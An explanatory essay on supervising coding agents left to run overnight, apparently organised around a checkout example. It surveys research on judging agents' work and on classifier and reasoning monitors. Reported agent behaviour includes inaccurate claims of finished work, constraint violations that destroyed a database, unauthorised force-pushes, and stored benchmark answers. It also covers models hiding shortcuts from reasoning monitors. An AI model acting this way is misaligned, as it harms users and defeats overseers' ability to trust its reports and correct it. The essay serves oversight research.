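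Giving the judge tools can improve its verdicts. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read the record of a run with judges that could also inspect the resulting files, databases and documents or search the web. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. A better model can partly make up for a lack of tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them. More reasoning didn't consistently help the judges that had tools, but allowing them more steps to gather evidence did.

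A judge can also be very accurate without watching the agent work if it has the right evidence and a narrow question. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), the judge received the task, the agent's output, a log of what the agent had changed and one criterion at a time. It agreed with human experts in 98.5% of cases. At that rate, it would judge all four requirements of a goal correctly about 94% of the time, if the errors were independent. The log probably matters because it shows changes to the files that the agent's closing message may leave out. In the checkout example, a judge with such a log could see that the agent had added a table of 1,000 stored answers, but it would still need a criterion that forbids them.

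### What agents claim about unfinished work

An evaluator that relies on the agent's account can be no more reliable than that account. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. The models ran in ordinary command-line tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and all the files fitted in their context windows. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

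By this lenient standard, the agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final report misled the user, either by claiming full coverage (52.8%) or by not mentioning the gap (27.5%). Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to coding work in general.

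Claude Code's evaluator could in principle compare such a report with the files the agent opened. This is harder when the agent delegates the reading to subagents, because their work goes into separate records and the main conversation may contain only their conclusions. In an experiment with six models, requiring subagents increased the number of complete reviews. But when a review was incomplete, the agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

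Codex tended to skip parts of a code base, so engineers at Trail of Bits built aicov, a tool that records which lines the agent has read. A goal can then require a certain result from aicov instead of a statement that the review is complete.

An agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built and improved other agents. The evidence didn't support nine of their final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of its final program but had never run the version it delivered. An agent makes the same error when it reports a p95 measured before its last edits.

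A judge's accuracy also depends on how it is asked to check a report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra real reports and the records that preceded them. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. They then had it list the claims and compare each with the records, looking for particular problems such as results from a different version of the code, and it found 87.0% with fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues developed both the procedure and the reference labels, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

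Owners can ask for something similar in the goal text: "For each requirement, show the command you ran after the last edit and its output." Hermes Agent's completion contracts have a field for such requests, and when the user fills it in, the judge can't mark the goal as met without concrete evidence.

### When the tests pass but the work isn't ready

Accurate evidence may still not support the agent's conclusion. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review and merge. The agent resolved the conflicts, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request still showed conflicts. In another session, an agent reported that its fix was running in production and healthy. The service was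 healthy, but it was still running the old version.

In both cases, a script that only ran the tests or checked the service's health would have returned 0 without connecting the result to the right version of the work. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, separates reporting the facts from reaching the right verdict and finds that agents can fail at either one alone. In a study of thirteen tasks, agents that reported the facts correctly didn't always reach the right verdict. Elsewhere in the paper, all 122 verdicts were correct, although 16 responses misstated facts.

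A maintainer might also reject a change that is in the right place and passes every test. Suppose the agent reaches 118 ms by adding three caches, each with different expiry rules. This satisfies both sentences of the goal, but the next programmer has to understand all three caches before changing a price. Maintainers also look for duplicated code, unnecessary dependencies and departures from the project's conventions. Tests can catch some of these problems, but many require judgement about what the project will need later. Codex's audit and Claude Code's evaluator can both consider such standards if the goal text mentions them.

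Fixed checks also reject acceptable work. In *AgentRewardBench*, the benchmarks' rule-based checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that human experts considered successful. A test that expects one exact error message would fail a checkout that displays a clearer one. Under a standing goal, the agent might then restore the worse message to pass the test.

Trail of Bits combined several checks when it looked for bugs in the Rust compiler. One model judged whether a candidate bug posed a real security risk, then a different model focused on whether a working demonstration had security consequences under Rust's threat model. Only candidates that passed both checks went to a person. The engineers reported only previously unreported bugs that they had confirmed in the current code. Trail of Bits writes that an expert still has to know what the maintainers would accept as a valid report.

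## What recorded sessions show and what people notice

The person who asked for an agent's work is usually the last to check it. In an ordinary session, that person sees each result within minutes and can reply "no, I meant the payment page". Many developers publish their transcripts with their code, so researchers can study what people object to and what happens next.

### How researchers found the objections

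*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis so far, covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software repositories. SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents as text files, recorded 14,789 of them between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 are command-line sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging, and come from the collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). About three-fifths of all the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, and most of the rest used Claude Code.

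Tang and colleagues count an episode of misalignment only if the developer visibly objects, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something still doesn't work. They therefore don't count an unrequested change that the developer accepts, never sees or quietly fixes in the editor. They compare the agent's behaviour with what the developer asked for or evidently meant, not with a general standard of good programming.

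GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It had to support every episode with quotations, but a second pass still removed nearly half of its 29,896 candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes. In some of the removed candidates, the model had marked an action as a fault although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. In others, it had marked a step as missing when the agent might have taken it outside the log.

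Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine (95% confidence interval: 89% to 96%). They also searched 30 sessions for episodes that the procedure had missed and rated its coverage at 1.77 out of 2. The count of visible objections is therefore fairly reliable, but the model's classification of the episodes is less so. It matched the experts' labels in 84% of cases for the form of the error, 72% for its cause and 64% for the severity of the damage.

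### What developers objected to

One episode can take several forms, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| What the agent did | All sessions | Editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | The developer wanted a minimal database change, and the agent built a full migration workflow |
| Misread the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | The developer asked for pages, and the agent made one page that scrolls endlessly |
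| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | The agent confirmed that ten of ten tasks were complete, but the feature failed when the developer tried it |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | A new test expected the year 1961 where the program returned 1936 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | The agent blamed old settings for errors that came from the current code |
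| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | The developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | The agent used syntax that the developer's shell doesn't support |

Broken constraints are the largest group, which fits the controlled experiments in which recent agents kept pursuing their goal but did not always respect its limits. Many of these constraints were about how to work, such as marking a task as done only after the developer had approved it. In a far more serious violation, a developer wanted users to log in without passwords, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the user database and destroyed the existing data. It then prepared another change that would have deleted the database again.

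In 27.56% of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken a constraint. Typically it reported that a condition was satisfied despite visible evidence that it wasn't. This combination is particularly bad for a standing goal because the same false statement hides the violation and can end the run.

The most common cause, at 36.49%, was failing to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. For example, some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. This label doesn't explain much, since it leaves open *why* the agent failed to follow the instruction. In another 26.85% of episodes, the log didn't reveal the cause at all. The remaining causes were more specific:

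- **An underspecified instruction (15.36%).** The developer who asked for pages hadn't described how visitors should move between them.
- **Acting too early (11.11%).** The agent that wrote the test with the wrong year had misunderstood what the function did.
- **Expanding the task (9.47%).** The agent treated the question about the slide as a request to change it.
- **Losing earlier context (4.30%).** One agent deleted something that the developer had asked it to keep.
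- **Preferring its own habits (2.44%).** Told to write minimal code, an agent added checks for data that the developer had already validated.

Lost context may be rare in these sessions because most were short. The median session had three user messages in editors and five in Claude Code, so relatively few would have gone through repeated compaction. An overnight run could well lose context more often.

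### How the episodes ended

The transcripts show a resolution for only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of those, the agent repaired the problem after the developer objected. In 5.52% the developer took over the work, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself.

Developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes, so after a repair that works they often just make the next request. These figures therefore don't mean that nine out of ten errors remained in the code. The 91.49% corresponds to about 1,376 episodes, or 8.5% of the total, so it doesn't mean that developers had to correct 91% of all errors.

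The definition of an episode also skews the count towards corrections by the developer. If an agent notices its own mistake first, the developer has nothing to object to, and the self-correction usually isn't counted. So the figures are weak evidence about how often agents would have fixed their errors without help. Self-correction was more common after badly formed commands, where the shell returns an error message immediately.

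Most episodes did little damage. In 90.50%, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust, and in 8.44% the damage was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. One agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to it. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents were safe on their own, since developers were often there to stop an error before it spread.

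### Editors, the command line and the trend

Developers objected less often on the command line, with 5.1 episodes per 100 user messages compared with 13.2 in editors. Constraint violations made up a larger share of the command-line episodes, but they were still less frequent there. Multiplying the rates by the shares gives roughly 2.5 violations per 100 messages on the command line and 4.3 in editors.

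A lower rate per message doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors for the same amount of work, because people tend to delegate broader tasks on the command line. Damage was also more extensive on the command line, where 31.03% of the episodes that caused damage affected the project as a whole, for example through changes on the wrong branch, compared with 12.70% in editors. Another 7.82% affected something outside the project, compared with 1.60% in editors. The agents and tasks differed between the two settings, so the interface may not be the cause, but the differences in the main forms of error persisted when Tang and colleagues compared only SpecStory sessions.

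The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted line drops by about 0.12, which is large compared with the average rates. Better models probably contributed, but the growing number of command-line sessions may have too, because those sessions had fewer episodes per message to begin with.

Meanwhile, constraint violations and inaccurate reports became a larger share of the remaining episodes. They may still have become rarer in absolute terms, but more slowly than faulty code did. The evidence is stronger for constraint violations, whose share rose significantly in both editor and command-line sessions. The share of inaccurate reports rose significantly only when the researchers combined the two types of session, so part of that rise may come from the shift to the command line, where such reports were more common.

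Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code and confident completion more readily than respect for a developer's constraints or honest reporting, because tests can measure the code. That would explain the pattern, but their data don't cover how the models were trained.

### What users interrupt, correct and keep

Baumann and colleagues first released SWE-chat in April 2026. By September it contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

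The pushback rate is about nine times the rate of episodes that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though their data include the early part of the same collection. Different definitions explain much of the gap. Baumann and colleagues classify each message separately and count it as pushback even if the user is only adding missing information or suggesting a different approach. Tang and colleagues can combine several messages into one episode, and they discard any without clear evidence of a breakdown. The 45.7% is better understood as a measure of how much people steer agents than of how often agents fail.

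People also discard a lot of what agents write. In the September version, 59.4% of the lines agents produced survived into the user's commits, the saved versions of the project. Users deleted almost 30%, and most of the remaining losses were lines someone had rewritten. In 92 of 100 sampled deletions, the code didn't reappear in any form.

The survival rate was 44.3% in the April version. The increase since then may not be due to better agents, because the collection also more than tripled in size and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

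A high survival rate can also mean that nobody read the code carefully. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where the user and the agent both contributed. But an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in the mostly agent-written commits. Users probably should have removed at least some of the extra code they kept.

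The worst sessions may be missing, because if a user throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit and the tool doesn't publish the log. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up a fifth of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Suppose two owners set the same checkout goal, and both agents move the fraud check, change the database schema against instructions and report an outdated p95. One owner watches and objects three times, while the other is asleep and later reads only the final message. Tang and colleagues' method would find three episodes in the first session and none in the second, so the unattended run would seem to have gone better.

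The same difficulty affects the trend. If developers read agents' work less closely than they used to, they would object less often even if the agents made as many errors. Reading habits may well have changed, since the share of SWE-chat sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% by the autumn.

Researchers can also compare an agent's claims with the rest of the transcript, whether or not anyone objected. According to Baumann and colleagues, an analysis of SWE-chat found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions. This figure covers only severe cases and is a share of sessions rather than episodes, so it isn't comparable with the 22.58% above. This method also can't detect errors that left no trace in the transcript, such as a slow payment page that the agent never opened.

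Long runs are rare in these records. The median Claude Code turn in SWE-chat took about 20 seconds, 90% took less than a minute and a half, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. By the time a user corrected the agent, it had usually done very little work on the wrong assumption. Under a standing goal, an agent that misreads a constraint can keep building on the mistake overnight.

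A standing goal's restarts make up for some of the missing supervision, but they expose faulty code more readily than broken constraints or false reports. Those are the two kinds of episode whose share has grown. So the low rate of lasting damage in recorded sessions may not hold for runs that nobody watches.

### Watching instead of doing

Psychologists studied this kind of supervision long before coding agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where the operator's job had become to monitor an automatic system and take over when it failed. The operator must be able to control the process by hand and to diagnose faults well enough to decide whether to shut it down. But skills deteriorate without practice, and automation removes the practice the operator needs for an emergency.

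Automation also removes the easy parts of the job first. This can make the difficult parts "more difficult", according to Bainbridge, quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020). The same page notes that people need time to switch from monitoring a system to controlling it.

Suppose the shop has a programmer who used to tune the checkout by hand and knew which database tables were slow. After a year of overnight goals, this programmer sees only the problems the agent couldn't solve, in code they haven't read. Bainbridge warned that someone who was once experienced but has since only monitored may now be inexperienced, and the two-part essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this warning to AI.

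The comparison with plant operators is imperfect. An operator may have to act while the process is running out of control, whereas a programmer can usually take a day to study a change and undo it. But a programmer rushing to repair a live checkout is in a position much closer to the operator's. The skills also differ, since Bainbridge was writing mainly about the deterioration of physical control skills.

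In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that can be automated to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In an ordinary session, the agent may do most of the reading and editing while the user still chooses the next step. With a standing goal and auto mode, the agent performs all four functions until the run ends.

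The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a design decision, separate from its capability. It defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. For example, if the goal is only to measure response times and list the options, the owner still chooses what to change.

### What a reviewer understands afterwards

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), later presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, compared close collaboration with delegation in a controlled study. Twenty students solved one programming task with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and a similar one with OpenHands, an agent that edits and runs code itself. They had 40 minutes with each tool. All used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent before.

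The agent made participants more productive. The share of correct solutions rose from 25% with Copilot to 60% with the agent. Among participants who solved the task, the average time they had to spend on it themselves fell from 25.1 to 12.5 minutes. The total time was similar, at 27.9 minutes with the agent, but they could have spent part of it on something else.

Using the agent seems to have reduced participants' understanding. Of the 20 participants, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the overall preference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The agent's actions surprised several of them. One asked whether the agent had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another hadn't expected ten new files of more than a thousand lines each.

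Participants ran the code themselves when using Copilot. When using the agent, they tended to ask it to run the code and to show and explain the changes. This saves time, but an agent that has misread the task may repeat the misreading in its explanation, as it may in Codex's completion audit.

One participant wrote of Copilot that "it's the bad code and errors" that helped them understand the changes. Someone who reviews only the result misses the failed attempts and has to work out why the final version looks as it does. In the morning, the shop's owner might find thirty changed files and a cache with an odd expiry rule. They might remove the rule, not knowing that the agent chose it after a simpler one showed customers the wrong price.

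In an earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite, programmers using code completion, a simpler tool than an agent, spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the burden of checking is greater with agents, but they couldn't measure checking time separately.

The study is small, and its participants were new to agents and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They rated their own understanding instead of being tested on it. The study did not compare people who followed an agent with people who saw only the result, so the idea that reviewing only at the end reduces understanding is only a plausible inference from it. A reviewer would have far more to reconstruct after an overnight run than after these 40-minute sessions.

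### When approval becomes routine

Reviewing every step can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people who have to approve many actions gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

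Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than people protecting their own projects, so real users might do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode, its automatic check, the default. But the decline within a session is hard to attribute to the artificial setting alone, and it matches what Bainbridge's work would suggest about monitoring for long periods. Adding more approval prompts to a standing goal would probably not help much by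 the fiftieth prompt.

Reviewing plans can cause the same fatigue. The second part of *AI and the ironies of automation* describes agents that present plans of 50 to 100 lines or more with complete confidence. Because most of the plans are fine, it is harder for reviewers to keep looking for a flawed one.

### Whether experienced users interrupt more selectively

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without manual approval but also interrupt it more. The share of sessions without any manual approval rose from roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to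 step in.

If so, a larger share of experienced users' interruptions should stop a real error. Suppose that 2 of a new user's 5 interruptions per 100 turns stop one. An experienced user might then stop a real error in 7 of 9 interruptions if they have better judgement, or in about 4 of 9 if they simply interrupt more often. The published rates fit both cases because they include all interruptions, whether or not they were justified.

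The rate could also rise for ordinary reasons. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so a new user could stop a bad command by refusing it. A user who had turned approvals off could stop the same command only by interrupting. Anthropic acknowledges this effect and adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks. The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so reaching 750 sessions took about five sessions a day. Most people who found the agent unhelpful would have left before reaching 750 sessions.

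Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. These figures also don't show whether experienced users interrupt more selectively. Anthropic doesn't report the reasons separately for new and experienced users, which would be a much better test.

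Evidence about users' knowledge of the subject supports the same conclusion but has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions. A model rated how well each user understood the task. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice, so experts delegated more at a time. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time for experts and 4% for novices.

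That suggests experts are better at rescuing a session. But one sign the model used to rate expertise was whether the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user, so it may have classified some people as experts partly because they had rescued the session. The rating concerns knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code or programming. A shop owner who has never written code could rate highly on a question about fraud checks and poorly on one about caching.

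There is better evidence that people in general are selective about *what* they examine. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. In SWE-chat, the step in which the agent finishes planning and asks to begin accounts for 0.1% of tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, so users can compare it with what they want, whereas a single command may show little about where the work is heading. The shop's owner would probably do better to read one short plan at 10 p.m. than to approve fifty commands before midnight.

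## Checking that a run still serves the intended goal

Even if the owner approves a good plan at 10 p.m., the work can go wrong at 2 a.m. Other programs and models can check the run while the owner sleeps, and what they find depends on what they compare:

| Comparison | Question about the checkout |
|---|---|
| Actions with the goal text | Is the agent still working on response time? |
| Actions with the constraints | Has it moved the fraud check or opened the live orders? |
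| Results with evidence the agent didn't produce | Is a purchase also faster when something else measures it? |
| The goal text with what the user now wants | Would the owner still set this goal? |

Only the last comparison needs the owner.

### Actions and the goal text

Some ways agents get stuck are simple enough for an ordinary program to recognise, such as repeatedly running the same failing command. LivePlan, a system by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, 2026), looks for such patterns during a run and steers the agent away from them. They built it for SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent instructed to find the bug, reproduce it, patch the code and validate the patch, in that order.

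Before SWE-agent carries out a step, LivePlan assigns the step to one of these phases and uses fixed rules to check for ten signs of trouble. Five of them block the step: editing before finding the bug, finishing without a patch, submitting without validation, repeating the same thoughts, and repeating the same actions in a loop. The other five, such as spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase, are weaker signs and don't block it.

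In both cases the agent receives advice about what to do next. A stronger model writes the advice unless it has already given some within the last five steps, in which case LivePlan sends a standard message. After five blocked steps in a row, LivePlan allows the next step so that the run can continue.

Fixed rules do the detecting because a model that has been asked for corrective advice tends to find something to correct. To test this, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues compared LivePlan with an advisor that reviewed the run every five steps. In one of those runs, the agent had just opened the exact place where the bug was when the advisor told it to keep looking. These are the shares of Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro that the agents solved:

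| Agent's model | No monitoring | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Across the three models, agents with regular advice also failed 44 tasks that they had solved without monitoring, compared with 11 for agents with LivePlan. LivePlan added an average of $0.08 to the cost of a task.

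Some of LivePlan's gain may be luck, because the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. On tasks where two unmonitored runs had the same outcome, the gains were about three-fifths as large, at 3 to 10 percentage points. But advice may also make the least difference on those tasks, so the smaller figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

The help also came from a stronger model than the one doing the work, and Liu, Dehghan and colleagues consider this a prerequisite. An owner who already uses the best available model can't get it. Standard messages alone raised the success rates by 2 to 6 points.

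LivePlan's *behavioural drift* means leaving the expected workflow, which differs from goal drift. About 86% of the unmonitored runs on SWE-bench Pro showed at least one sign of behavioural drift. Many of those runs must have succeeded, since MiniMax-M2.5 solved more than half of its tasks. LivePlan would probably stop a checkout agent that was about to submit without running the tests. It wouldn't stop one that found, patched and validated something in the tax module, or one that stored the benchmark's answers and then ran every test. The seven-step limit would need adjusting for performance work, which involves a lot of measuring.

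To notice the tax module, something has to read what the agent is doing and compare it with the goal. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use language models to make this comparison after the run. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Each of seven judges examines one aspect of the run, such as whether the plan suited the goal, whether the actions followed the plan, or whether the result satisfied the user's request. The aspects are judged separately because an agent can follow its plan exactly even if the plan could never bring the p95 below 120 ms.

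Human experts had marked 281 errors in the records of 59 runs by research agents, which answer questions by searching the web. The judges found 267 of these errors (95%) and gave the right location for 241 (86%), whereas a single general judge found at most 154 (55%). These figures cover only the errors that the experts had marked, so they don't show how many false alarms the judges raised.

The evidence for coding is much thinner. The coding agent in the study didn't write out a plan, and Jia and colleagues used only the judges for logical consistency, tool calls and efficiency. After they tuned the prompts automatically, the consistency judge found 83% of the relevant errors, up from 50%, but the set contained only 31 runs. There are no coding results for the judges that matter most here, those that compare the plan or the result with the goal. An owner who wants this kind of check should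 at least have the agent write its plan to a file and keep it up to date.

### How many actions to sample

Having a model judge every action of an overnight run can be expensive, so a reviewer may check a random sample, as Bai and colleagues did to measure goal retention in long builds. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps on the checkout and 2% of them, or 20 steps, serve some other goal. The chance that a random sample of 100 steps includes at least one of the 20 is about:

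> 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The exact figure is 88%, because the reviewer wouldn't draw the same step twice. The figure is the same whether the 20 steps are scattered over the night or all come at the end, as long as the sample is random. Drawing 25 steps from each quarter of the run takes no more work and also shows roughly when the agent drifted from the goal.

If 999 steps are fine and one deletes the live orders, the same sample has only a 10% chance of including that step. The reviewer would have to read 870 steps for an 87% chance of finding it, and by then the orders would already be gone.

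Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every bad step they see. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of noticing the drift falls to about 80% and the chance of noticing the deletion to 8%. Sampling therefore suits gradual drift, which leaves many traces and which the owner can usually undo by restoring an earlier version of the code. Every irreversible action needs a check before it happens.

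### Actions and the constraints

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model separate from the agent checks whether the user has authorised an action before the agent runs a shell command, makes a web request or changes something outside the project. According to Anthropic, whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on the shared server.

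The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the output mainly because it may contain planted instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

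A fast filter first checks each action and errs towards blocking. If it objects, the classifier looks again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic has published these results:

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | It missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | It missed 5.7% |
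| Dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 1,053 | It missed 11%, and the testers missed 86% |

The figure for overeager actions is the most relevant to a standing goal, but it rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. A standing goal may make this mistake more likely, because a couple of sentences written in the evening have to serve as consent for everything the agent does overnight.

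Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that nobody had explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

In auto mode, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, since the user can review and undo them through version control. The classifier could stop the agent from opening the live orders with a password it happened to find, but it would never examine an edit that moves the checkout's fraud check to a different place in the payment steps. To catch that edit, the owner needs a test, or a script that reports any change to the fraud check or the code that calls it. The script checks every edit, so catching the change doesn't depend on which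 edits are sampled.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An overnight run then waits until morning, while a run without a user interface ends. Wrong blocks alone should rarely trigger either limit, because the classifier wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of ordinary calls.

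In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, one user reports that the classifier interrupted a run that "was drifting from what I'd originally asked". So the classifier can sometimes catch goal drift, though one story chosen by Anthropic is little evidence of how often it does. The same user still verifies every call by hand when the agent works on production systems, and Anthropic recommends that users review such high-stakes changes themselves.

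When auto mode was new, Willison objected that a model may decide differently each time and preferred a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. A sandbox is clearly better for a limit the owner can state in advance. If the agent's environment contains neither the live orders nor a password for them, it doesn't matter whether a classifier would have stopped the agent 83% or 99% of the time. Anthropic points out that a sandbox takes more work, because the user has to configure each new capability. The two work well together, since the classifier can judge the actions the sandbox has to allow.

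### Why written reasoning isn't enough

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a model reading another model's reasoning had caught the other model subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. If the agent writes "the benchmark always sends the same requests, so I'll store the answers", a monitor can flag the plan before the agent changes any code.

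AI companies also use models to monitor their own staff's coding agents, as OpenAI did in its replay of Codex sessions. At Anthropic, where auto mode is the default, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to end processes on roughly two thousand machines. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. In another case, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In both cases, a monitor could identify the problem from the action alone, whatever the agent had written about it.

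This matters because training can make what a model writes differ from what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while the features of solutions that usually go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

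Suppose a monitor reads only the reasoning and catches every shortcut the model mentions. Out of 1,000 shortcuts, it would have missed 112 at the start of this training and 364 at the end. Someone who saw only the monitor's reports would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the silence. OpenAI found something similar in 2025, when penalising "bad thoughts" mostly taught models to hide their intent. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

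The finding comes from a single small run, so the percentages probably don't carry over to the agent in the checkout. Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the reasoning is still worth reading. A suspicious sentence is good evidence that something is wrong, but not finding one only weakly suggests that everything is fine. The owner also can't know what kind of training shaped the model's reasoning, and needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

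### Results and outside evidence

The harness produces some of this evidence automatically. Codex and Claude Code save a log of each session on the user's computer, including the commands the agent ran. A reading tracker such as aicov, from Trail of Bits, adds a record of what the agent has read. The security firm Asymmetric Research has a similar tool that turns the session log into ranges of lines the agent read and notes the subtask for which it read each range. The tool shows these lines in green, with how often the agent read them.

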